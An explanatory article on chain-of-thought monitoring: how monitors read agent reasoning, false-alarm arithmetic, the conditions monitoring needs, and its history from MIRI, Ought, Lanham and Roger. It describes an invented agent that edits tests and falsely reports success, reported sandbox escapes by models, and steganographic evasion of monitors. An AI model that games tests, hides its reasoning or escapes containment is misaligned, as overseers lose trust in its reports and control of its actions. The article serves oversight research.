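# Chain-of-thought monitoring: reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and whether the idea could have come sooner

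## What is chain-of-thought monitoring, and what must be true for it to work?

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer a question or take an action. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT), or reasoning trace. Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing these systems by reading that text and flagging signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task or get around a restriction. A person can do this, but more often a second AI model, called a CoT monitor, does it.

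Developers first had models write out their reasoning because it improved their answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) introduces oversight as a later use of the same text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the case for it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose writers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. They called it a promising but imperfect extra layer of safety and warned that the conditions it depends on may not last. According to *early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments now use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment, although "monitor" there also covers models that see only a system's actions.

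### Models, tokens and traces

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which turn the text so far into lists of numbers and pass them up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the output of the layer below. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again from the bottom layer.

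A model computes with numbers inside its layers, called activations, which nobody can yet read the way we read a sentence. Korbak and colleagues thought in 2025 that reliable tools for reading them would need further research breakthroughs. The reasoning trace is appealing because it is already in words.

Models come to write a trace in two ways. In prompted chain of thought, an ordinary language model writes out steps before its answer because the prompt tells it to think step by step or includes a few worked examples. A reasoning model does this by default, and at much greater length, because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the grade depends only on the final result, such as whether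 a number is right or a program runs, and not on the reasoning that led to it. The space where the model writes its trace is often called a scratchpad, and many products hide it from the user.

Monitoring matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out open-ended tasks on their own by running code, browsing the web or using other software. Overseers want agents to be monitorable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The reasoning trace is part of that evidence.

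### From trace to flag

In its simplest form the procedure runs like this:

1. The agent receives a task, writes some reasoning and proposes an action, such as a command to run or a file to change.
2. The monitor receives the trace together with the proposed action, and usually the task and the recent history as well.
3. The monitor returns a suspicion score, say between 0 and 1.
4. A program compares the score with a threshold that the overseers chose in advance.
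5. If the score is below the threshold, the action goes ahead. If it is above, the program blocks the action, swaps in a safer one or sends the case to a person.

The monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent. In the early work that Korbak and colleagues survey, researchers mostly used a weaker model and told it in a prompt what to look for.

A real deployment differs from the list mainly in timing. To block an action, the monitor must finish before the agent moves on, and this slows everything down, so companies have often read the record afterwards. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, with the review arriving some 30 minutes later. If a colleague has already merged the code into the product by then, the monitor's score can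 warn people about the code but comes too late to block it.

OpenAI has since described a more elaborate system in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first check needs the least computing power. Small classifiers, called activation probes, look for worrying patterns in the agent's internal numbers, and OpenAI sets them to miss little, which means accepting more false alarms. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that a random 5% of the activity the probes let through also goes to the second check. In that check, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test. Internal coding traffic and the largest reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to this second check. If the reviewing model flags something, an investigating agent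 reconstructs the events and can run code to test its findings. Diario TI's *OpenAI* explains that, for sensitive work, a further automated step compares the transcript with network logs before any person is alerted.

Diario TI also reports a case from September 2026. During a training run, a model used DNS queries (the lookups that turn web names into addresses) to reach the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The account is OpenAI's own, and because the system combines several kinds of evidence, we can't tell from it how much the reasoning trace alone contributed.

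### An invented example: the agent that edits the tests

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair the part of its billing software that rounds totals. The software has 40 automated tests, small programs that each check one result against an expected figure. Three fail, and the agent's task is to get all 40 to pass.

The agent tries several repairs, but none works. It then opens the test file, changes three expected values to match what the broken code returns, reruns the tests, and reports that it has fixed the rounding and that all 40 tests now pass.

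This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model for office work, lists some common forms in agents, including weakening the grader and fabricating evidence that the work is complete. It doesn't count ordinary mistakes or unfinished work as reward hacking unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation. For example, an agent that gave up and honestly reported three failing tests would not be reward hacking.

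A customer who reads only the closing report sees a success. The list of actions also shows a few edits to the billing code, an edit to the tests, and a clean run. But programmers often edit tests for good reasons. For example, the company may have changed its rounding rule in March without anyone updating the expected figures. The actions fit that explanation as well as they fit misbehaviour, so a monitor that is given only the actions might return a score of 0.4, under a threshold of 0.7.

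Adding the trace can help the monitor both catch misbehaviour and avoid false alarms. In one version, the trace contains the lines, "I can't find what breaks the refund cases. If I set the expected totals to what the code returns now, the suite passes and the task counts as done." The score goes to 0.95, and the case is sent to a person. In another version, the agent finds the March rule in the documentation, checks the three figures against it by hand and concludes that the tests are out of date. The edit is identical, but the score drops to 0.1, which avoids a false alarm.

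A reader could have caught this particular cheat without the trace by running the original tests on the new code, but reading the trace takes less work. The trace has a larger advantage over the agent's closing report, which the agent has every opportunity to tidy up. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that someone reading only the visible answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which a model's trace acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint.

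The trace might also mislead the monitor. If it contains only the true but bland line "Update the tests to match current behaviour", it could lower the score of an edit that deserved a closer look. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which a monitor missed 19% of violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full trace.

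### How many flags are real?

A monitor that catches most misbehaviour can still produce mostly false alarms, because most of what it reads is innocent. Three quantities decide the matter: the base rate b (the share of runs that contain misbehaviour), the catch rate c (the share of those that the monitor flags) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of innocent runs that it flags too). The share of flags that are real is then

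bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

If the coding agent cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs (1%), a monitor with a catch rate of 80% flags 80 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 runs, it adds 495 false alarms. A reviewer who checks all 575 flags then finds cheating in about one in seven. The table gives this case and three variations, all with invented figures.

| Base rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
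|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 5% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | about 50 | 55% |

The first three rows use the same monitor and vary only how often models cheat. A monitor that looks excellent in a training environment where models cheat constantly may therefore be close to useless in a deployment where they rarely do. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) likewise concludes that current AI auditors' ability to tell sabotaged research from honest research would not carry over to settings where sabotage is rare. With the higher threshold in the last row, the monitor misses 20 more cheats, but the reviewer has about 110 cases to check instead of 575.

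A second reader also changes the numbers. If an investigating agent reviews the 575 flags and confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, about 97 cases reach a person, 72 of them real. At ten minutes a case, that is 16 hours of human work instead of 96. This estimate assumes that the two readers make unrelated mistakes, which may be too optimistic. According to Exame, AISI has warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

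It also matters which innocent runs the monitor flags. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested monitors that read either an agent's final report or the report plus a full log of its actions. It counted false alarms on honest failures separately from those on honest successes, and set 20% as the highest acceptable false-alarm rate on honest failures. If 2,000 of the 10,000 runs above were honest failures, a monitor at that limit would raise 400 false alarms on them alone.

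How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful when the agent is simply made to try again, since another attempt takes few resources. False positives are a bigger problem when each one wakes an engineer.

### Five conditions

The monitor in the example caught the cheat because several things were true at once, and any of them could have been otherwise.

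**The model has to write a trace.** An ordinary language model may answer straight away unless someone prompts it to reason. Even a reasoning model may skip the trace on some tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no chain-of-thought tokens. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, where a model must reason in text to do the task, and propensity, where it could manage without but tends to write its reasoning out anyway. A monitor can use traces written for either reason, but only necessity offers some assurance that a missing trace means no misbehaviour, because further training can change a tendency.

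**The written reasoning must be part of the computation that produces the answer.** A model could in principle compute an answer inside its layers and write a plausible justification afterwards. There is an argument from the transformer's design that on long enough problems the written steps must contribute to the result. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete and still consider them a useful layer of oversight, although the missing part may be the incriminating one. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. If an agent can do serious damage without it, this condition can fail when monitoring is most needed.

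Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects what actually produced the answer, and it differs from correctness. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics problems, observes that a trace the model needs can still contain a wrong derivation, so a monitor can read a real part of the model's process and still get incorrect mathematics from it.

**The trace must be legible, meaning that a reader can understand it.** Models learn from human writing, so they tend to use words the way people do, but outcome-based reinforcement learning does not reward them for continuing to do so. A trace could drift into private shorthand that still works for the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the trace includes all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output.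 The distinction is useful because a trace can have one without the other. For example, a trace in clear English may omit the decisive step.

**Developers must not have trained the trace to look good.** They train a model's ordinary output to appear helpful and harmless, and Korbak and colleagues argue that the prompted reasoning of an ordinary language model comes under the same pressure, which makes it less trustworthy. Outcome-based reinforcement learning largely removes this pressure because it rewards the model for its results, not for how the trace reads. The trace may therefore include things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to cheat. If a developer then penalises bad intentions in the trace, the model may stop stating them but still cheat.

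Training can also affect the trace indirectly. The same weights write both the trace and the answer, so training the answer to please people can change the trace too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief* (2026) to avoid, other things being equal, training traces to "look nice". It also declines to recommend publishing traces, because an audience would give companies a reason to clean them up. Some kinds of training on the trace may still be acceptable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output, rather than for being innocent. The method involves no monitor during training, and the paper reports that monitors did better afterwards. The result comes from a few experimental set-ups and provides little evidence yet about the largest models.

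**There must be misbehaviour worth catching and an affordable way to look for it.** An agent with access to a company's servers has far more opportunity to scheme than a model that only answers trivia. Agents also produce far more text than people can read. Help Net Security reports that humans at Anthropic reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of internal coding agents. The reader therefore has to be another model, good enough to follow an argument and cheap enough to run on nearly everything.

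The price of AI code review gives some idea of what monitoring costs, since the work is similar, although code reviewers look for bugs rather than deceit. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports that the median cost of reviewing a proposed code change ranges from $0.19 in the cheapest of three service tiers to $7.90 in the most thorough. Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) adds the expense of storing every reasoning step and tool call, and cites Anthropic's finding that real-time classifiers for policy violations can raise the cost of running a model by over 20%. A company that can afford monitoring must also turn it on. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Diario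 TI notes that the trouble began in evaluations where OpenAI did not have its misbehaviour monitors running.

### Three meanings of "obvious"

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The fact that reading a model's written plans sounds obvious once someone has described the method is therefore weak evidence that it was obvious earlier. The five conditions were also not all met at the same time, so "was it obvious?" has to be split into three questions, whose answers may have different dates.

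A person can conceive of chain-of-thought monitoring by imagining a machine that reasons in words and an overseer who reads them, even if no working system exists. Dated papers and posts provide evidence of when someone first did this.

Someone could have tried chain-of-thought monitoring as soon as a model could write some reasoning that a person or another model could read. Prompted chain of thought would have been enough, even if the results were poor. The date also depends on who had access to the models. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, saw its first convincing results on training reasoning models in mid-2023, so a few people there could have experimented on such models well before outsiders knew they existed.

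Chain-of-thought monitoring would have worked only once all five conditions held at the same time. A failed experiment in 2021 would show that one of them was missing, not that the idea was bad. A long gap between the first date and this one would suggest that the idea had to wait for the technology. If the method would have worked for years before anyone used it, the delay needs another explanation. The method may also stop working at some later date. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable.

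## Who proposed reading a model's reasoning before reasoning models existed?

Several people published versions of the idea between November 2021 and March 2023, at least a year and a half before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Some wanted models that were easier to understand, and others wanted a safer way to train models. A post Tamera Lanham published in August 2022 describes chain-of-thought monitoring in nearly its present form.

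### Older relatives of the idea

Psychologists had long asked people to think aloud while solving problems. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that such reports can be good evidence of how someone is solving a problem, provided the person only voices what they are already attending to. Asking people afterwards why they did something is riskier, because they may have to guess. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected cases where people guessed wrong in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

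A chain of thought looks like a think-aloud report because the model writes it before the answer. But it could still be closer to the shoppers' explanations, and much of the later argument is about how to tell which it is.

Researchers were training machine-learning models to write out reasons by about 2017. That year Wang Ling and colleagues, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, used about 100,000 algebra problems with solutions explained in ordinary language to train a model that wrote its working before choosing an answer. They wanted better answers and explanations that people could follow, and were not trying to catch models misbehaving.

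### MIRI's visible thoughts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, brought the idea into AI safety with its Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI (2021) proposed that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand and perhaps more capable.

Testing this required examples of written-out thinking. MIRI chose text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Human authors would write the story along with the dungeon master's thoughts at each step. In MIRI's sample, a student at a magical academy hears a shout at breakfast. In the dungeon master's thoughts, a fire mage has just found a zombie, and the student's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate speaks only after these thoughts, worrying aloud that the mage will set the academy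 on fire.

The thoughts had to help produce the story rather than explain it afterwards. MIRI planned to retrain a large model such as GPT-3 to work in two modes. One would predict the next thought from the history, and the other would write the next passage from the history plus that thought. If this worked, an untrained observer could read the thoughts and predict where the story was going. Someone could also change the story by editing a thought.

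Producing the dataset was the hard part. A full run had about 1,000 steps, with some 250 words of thoughts at each. It came to roughly 300,000 words and took a skilled author about two months. MIRI guessed it would need about 100 runs, or 20 author-years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and a further $1 million to anyone who could produce 100.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, said he had little hope for the safety plans that the project might support. But he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky still wanted evidence on whether modern AI systems could be made to think in readable steps. Soares noted that many safety proposals already relied on humans being able to interpret an AI's thoughts, for example to spot early signs of deception. So the general hope predates November 2021. MIRI had first tried to run the project privately, in the middle of that year, because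 the method might also make models more capable.

MIRI warned that GPT-3 might not be able to use the data at all and that the project might need a later model. By January 2022 it had accepted one partial run, which was 266 steps long at the time. In March 2023 it replaced the $20,000 prizes with a rate of $10 per step. It shut the project down on 31 May 2024 with a one-line notice that reported no trained model.

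MIRI had assumed that people would have to write the thoughts by hand, but within months of the announcement, other researchers were getting models to write out steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The project's operators would watch and edit the thoughts, but MIRI didn't propose an automated reader or a rule for stopping an action, both of which are now part of what we mean by monitoring.

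### Ought and the supervision of process

In April 2022, Ought (2022), a machine-learning lab that wanted to use AI to improve human reasoning, made a different argument for looking at reasoning. Its essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, distinguished outcome-based systems, which learn from whether their final results score well, from process-based systems, which work through steps that people understand and developers supervise directly.

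The essay's example is finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A process-based system would clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A person can judge each step without waiting years to see whether the advice was good. Similarly, engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope before it unfolded in space, because they understood the plan and the parts.

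Ought gave two reasons for preferring this approach. First, long-range forecasts and policy decisions may have no outcome data to train on. Second, a capable enough system trained on outcome scores will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. The coding agent in the first section that rewrote its tests is a small case of this.

The plan depends on breaking long tasks into short pieces that each make sense alone, which Ought called factored cognition. It also depends on developers not tuning the whole system for results. The essay conceded that training end to end could almost always improve any single measure, and that such systems had won in vision and language processing. One reader also doubted the safety argument, thinking that the failures of a system trained for a known outcome might be easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with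 thousands of hand-written lines.

Ought built Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, on these principles. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* (2023) says that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the idea from Ought's essay but credited it mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano. It adds that a descendant of the idea is now called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* tested rewarding each correct step in mathematics. A grader trained this way was more reliable than one trained on final answers. The researchers suggested that the method might also be better for safety, but they didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

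Process supervision and chain-of-thought monitoring both involve reading a model's steps, but process supervision uses the reading as a training signal, so the model learns to write steps that its graders approve of. Monitoring mostly requires developers not to train on the steps, so a lab that supervises them thoroughly may make them unreliable for monitoring. Ought's partial solution was to give each step so little context that the model would have little opportunity to scheme across steps.

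### Lanham's "externalized reasoning oversight"

Lanham posted *Externalized Reasoning Oversight* on 3 August 2022, while she was in SERI MATS, a training programme for new AI safety researchers. Her summary of the plan begins, "Force a language model to think out loud". Overseers would then search the reasoning itself for deception, power-seeking and other thinking they disapproved of.

By this time prompted chain of thought was producing some of the best results on reasoning tests. She cited a score of 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. This gave her a practical argument that MIRI had lacked the year before. Developers were already getting models to write out steps because it made them more capable, so a safety method could use text that would exist anyway. She thought the method should offer stronger guarantees than checking outputs alone if three conditions held.

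**Overseers must be able to assess whether the reasoning is authentic.** She admitted that she defined authenticity only vaguely, as whatever would justify trusting that disapproved reasoning could not go undetected. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, a 2023 post by Fabien Roger, breaks her notion into three parts. The reasoning should be complete, leaving out no important step; straightforward, with no hidden messages; and causally responsible for the answer, so that the model isn't writing one thing and deciding on other grounds.

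Her tests would rely on people being able to both read and edit a chain of thought. For instance, if someone changes a step and the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that step. She had drafted several tests but called them far from foolproof. She kept them in a separate document behind a makeshift CAPTCHA, hoping to stop web scrapers from adding them to a future model's training data, where they could help the model pass.

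**Developers may have to build models that reason authentically.** One suggestion was to give a model fewer layers. It could then compute less internally, so it would depend more on its written steps, which might make up for the lost depth. Another was to train a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal numbers while it was still reasoning, and then train the model to make that guess fail. This would make the model less likely to settle on an answer before writing the steps meant to lead to it. She stressed that such models must stay reasonably competitive with ordinary ones, or nobody would use them.

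**Someone has to oversee the reasoning.** She described automated tools that would scan a deployed model's reasoning in real time, before the model acted on it. The tools could be simpler than the model they monitored. The tools would block the action and raise an alarm if they found reasoning the overseers didn't approve of.

This is the basic procedure in use today. The post doesn't set a threshold, estimate false alarms or test the procedure on a misbehaving model, but these gaps are more in the engineering than in the idea.

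Lanham also considered rewarding the model for reasoning that humans approved of. She warned that this could amount to optimising against the overseers' means of seeing inside the model. The model might learn to obscure its reasoning or to hide messages in innocent-looking text (steganography). Yudkowsky had made the general point two months earlier in his *List of Lethalities*, arguing that optimising against an interpreted thought also optimises against the ability to interpret it. Lanham applied this point to written reasoning, and the rule against training reasoning traces to look good comes from the same worry.

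In the post, she called the direction "broadly actionable now", meaning that useful research on all three conditions could start immediately and in parallel. That is a weaker claim than saying a monitor would have worked on the models of 2022, and she said that any of the conditions might prove impossible to meet. She soon joined Anthropic as a research resident, where she grew more worried that ordinary progress would replace written reasoning with something opaque, though she still thought it sensible for a few people to bet on the existing trend. In July 2023 she posted Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which announced two papers on the first condition.

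### The argument under the post

The comments raised most of the objections that researchers still debate, even though there was no reasoning model to examine yet.

#### Harm that nobody planned

One commenter drew an analogy with how humans drive other species to extinction. Usually people clear a forest or spray a pesticide for some other purpose, and the animals die as a side effect. If a powerful AI harmed humans in this way, it might never think about harming them, so a reader looking for hostile thoughts would find none. To raise the alarm, the overseer would itself have to work out the consequences of a very complicated plan.

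Lanham accepted that other dangers would remain even if her research succeeded. She was looking for reasoning that people would disapprove of if they saw it, such as a model's plan to gain power or resist changes to its goals. Another suggestion, made in a separate reply, was to use several different models to look for harmful side effects, each also reasoning in the open. The commenter answered that somebody would still have to know which questions to ask them. In the commenter's view, asking an AI to choose the questions was much the same as asking it what we should do, which assumes that its values are already sound.

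Another participant was more hopeful and proposed training models on many examples where they should consider human welfare, expecting the habit to generalise. The original commenter gave that about a 10% chance.

I think the objection shows that monitoring wouldn't be enough by itself, but it does little to weaken Lanham's narrower claim. Later measurements of how much monitors catch can test that claim. They are relevant to the objection only when they include harm the agent didn't intend.

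#### Deciding is easier than explaining

A second critic pointed out that people find many decisions easier to make than to justify. A model that had to spell everything out would incur what the critic called a "legibility penalty" and lose to models that didn't. The penalty would be small in mathematics and programming, where the work is already done in explicit steps.

Someone else agreed, arguing from history that readable components such as chain of thought can always add a little to the best system of the day, but that a larger system trained end to end tends to win in the long run. The same person thought this might not matter, because mathematics, programming and other work that people do through a computer might be enough for AI to transform the economy. An AI that controlled a nuclear fusion reactor would perform much worse if it had to explain each adjustment in words, but AI's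 main successes had not been in physical control.

The critic also worried that a chain of thought might never bring together two distant fields that the model knew separately, because models learn from text that mostly records one person's reasoning. The reply was that training data also contains conversations, and that a prompt could stage a debate between, say, an economist and a historian. The critic answered that the model would then combine their knowledge only as well as two humans would.

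Researchers can now measure whether the penalty is real by comparing how models perform with and without written reasoning. The performance of reasoning models on code and mathematics is also relevant to the hope that those fields would be enough.

#### Rewards that bend the language

The same critic predicted that training a model on whether its conclusions were correct would make the language of its reasoning drift away from normal English. The model would gain by packing more into each token than a human writer does, and by expressing ideas people have no words for. Developers could penalise it for departing from normal English, but this would keep the reasoning looking human without making it authentic.

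A commenter from Ought, Stuhlmüller and Byun's company, welcomed Lanham's proposal and said that the main difference between the two programmes was that Ought avoided training the whole reasoning process on its results. Lanham had left open the possibility of such training.

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, which followed within two weeks, explained the worry in more detail. Suppose developers sample many chains of thought and train the model on those that end in high scores. Suppose also that the model sees a useful clue at the first step that it can't see later. Because the same thing can be said in many ways, some choices of wording or punctuation will match the clue by chance. If a later step picks up on the match, the chain scores better and is kept for training. After enough rounds of training, the text carries a code that humans can't see. This can happen without the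 model intending to deceive anyone.

The proposal included a penalty for straying from the original model, which the post expected the hidden code to slip past. A commenter showed that it would not slip past for free. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)),

where q(x) is the probability that the original model gives to a piece of text x and p(x) the probability that the new model gives it. If the original model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" or "I could use a snack", and the new model always writes the first in a given situation, the divergence is log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. A free choice between two phrases can also carry one bit of hidden information, so the penalty charges for exactly what the model hides.

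The reply was that all useful training moves a model away from its starting point, so nobody could tell the bits used for a code from the bits used for getting better at the task. The commenter still thought it would be easier for a model to change the visible content of its reasoning than to hide a code in its grammar. They agreed that experiments would have to settle this. Another reader, who had already been thinking about forcing a game-playing system to put its internal state into words, suggested having a separate model paraphrase the text at each step. This would scramble most codes while keeping the meaning.

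Researchers now test the prediction about drift by studying how readable reasoning traces remain after outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the prediction about steganography by trying to train models to reason in hidden codes.

#### Is authenticity just interpretability again?

The most searching comment was about the first condition. The commenter wrote that if we could check in general that a model's visible reasoning was complete, correct and faithful, we would have solved most of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. We might even have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, getting a model to report what it knows even when a human can't check. Nobody knew how to do either, so it wasn't clear that Lanham had made the task any easier.

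One commenter raised a related concern that people often reason deceptively even in private, inventing respectable grounds for decisions they have already made, and that a language model might do the same. Nisbett and Wilson had reported something close to this in people. Lanham's side answered this concern more directly, saying that good tests should detect when the displayed reasoning isn't what produces the conclusion. Splitting the work across separate contexts might also leave less room for a long chain of motivated reasoning. A further reply proposed corrupting some of the tokens, or some of the model's internal numbers, to see what changed.

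These replies make particular failures easier to detect, but they don't give the general guarantee the commenter asked for. A test that catches a decorative step may not detect a step the model left out. The evidence on how much such tests can detect starts with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham and colleagues, and continues with *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), which applies similar interventions to models trained to reason.

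### Roger's weaker condition

Roger, writing in March 2023, thought that overseers could manage without full authenticity. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* makes three predictions about the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive work:

1. They will have language models at their core.
2. Those models will be unable to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass.
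3. They will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

He put the chance that all three were true at around 20%, on the assumption that such systems arrived before 2030.

The second prediction rests on a rough calculation. A transformer performs about one serial step per layer in each forward pass, and Roger expected models before 2030 to have fewer than 2,000 layers. A person needs minutes to devise a complex deception, which is more than 100,000 steps if a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. Writing lets a model take many more steps. Even if only one token in ten helped, a text of 4,000 tokens would allow 400 times as many steps as a single pass. Roger acknowledged that the comparison with neurons is loose, and a network might plan in fewer steps than a brain.

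If he was right, Lanham had asked for more than overseers needed. A model could skip small steps or invent a reason for a simple answer without creating much danger. Dishonest explanations of trivial matters would mainly cause false alarms. The model only had to be unable to do the most dangerous planning without putting some of it into words, and those words had to contain no hidden messages. This also offers a way around the comparison with interpretability, because a limit on what a model can compute silently would provide some of the assurance that Lanham wanted from tests.

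This approach depends on predictions about technology, and Roger listed ways they could be wrong. New architectures might allow more internal steps, and reinforcement learning might become strong enough to produce a private language more efficient than English. A model with exceptional skill at hacking or manipulation might also do great damage without long planning.

Roger pictured many language models sending each other written messages, with an oversight system that would summarise their work, pick out novel behaviour and flag critical steps to humans. This resembled Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, in which some AI systems write plans, others criticise them, and simpler agents carry out the chosen one. Roger thought a strict version of Drexler's model would be too limited to compete, and a loose one would have the same safety problems as the setup he had pictured.

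Roger also worked out how reliable the oversight would have to be. Suppose the system produces one deceptive plan an hour and the overseers miss one in a million. Over ten years it would produce about 87,600 plans, and the chance that the overseers missed at least one would be about 8%. If feedback from each caught plan lengthened the gap before the next by 1%, the system would produce only about 680 plans in the decade, and he put the risk at 0.06%.

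The second figure assumes that the feedback makes the model plot less often without making its plots harder to read. Lanham had warned about this assumption seven months earlier. If training on the caught plans also taught the model to conceal the rest, the miss rate would rise above one in a million, and the apparent gain could disappear. Roger regarded steganography as a serious problem for this reason, and a few papers on it followed, including *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* in October 2023 and *Some Negative Steganography Results* that December.

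## Why would a model's written reasoning carry real computation?

Roger's estimate of how much a model could plan silently relied on the fixed number of layers in a transformer. This number limits how many steps, each depending on the last, the model can do before it must write a token. Researchers call this limit the model's serial depth. If a problem needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to write an intermediate result into its text and continue from there, so the trace carries part of the computation.

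### How a result gets back to the first layer

Suppose a model has 60 layers and has reached the 500th token of a text. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token's position. Layer 20 at position 500 can use what layer 19 computed there and, through a mechanism called attention, what layer 19 computed at earlier positions. It can't use anything from layer 20 or above. Information can therefore move from earlier positions to later ones, but only by moving up a layer each time.

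Now suppose layer 55 at position 500 computes the carry in a long sum. At position 501, only layers 56 to 60 can use it, so the model has just five more steps to build on it. To get the carry to layer 1, the model has to write a token that expresses it. All 60 layers can then work on that token.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls these routes "up", "right" and "down", and only a written token provides a way down. The paper defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. A longer prompt barely changes this depth, because the model has 60 layers whether the prompt is ten words or ten thousand. But a trace of 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 60,000 layers, with readable text at 1,000 points along it.

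Counting layers is imprecise because one layer contains many operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break each layer down into operations on at most two numbers. Adding four numbers then takes two rounds (adding two pairs at once, then adding the two sums), and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 has 26 layers and a depth of at most 4,490 rounds, and the 27-billion-parameter version has 62 layers and a depth of at most 11,662 rounds.

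Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different set of basic operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers at each position, S is the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to this, doubling the length of the lists adds 240, and doubling the layers adds 4,920.

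A model can therefore grow much larger without becoming much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth had risen only slowly in openly released models. They also report that OpenAI's Pachocki said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The limit would rise steeply in designs with recurrent depth, which pass internal states through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token.

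### Swapping five cups

Tracking a series of swaps shows what the limit means in practice. Put cups A, B, C, D and E in positions 1 to 5, then swap the cups in these positions, in order: 1 and 2, 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 1 and 3, 2 and 4. The arrangements are:

ABCDE → BACDE → BECDA → BEDCA → AEDCB → ADECB → ADEBC → EDABC → EBADC.

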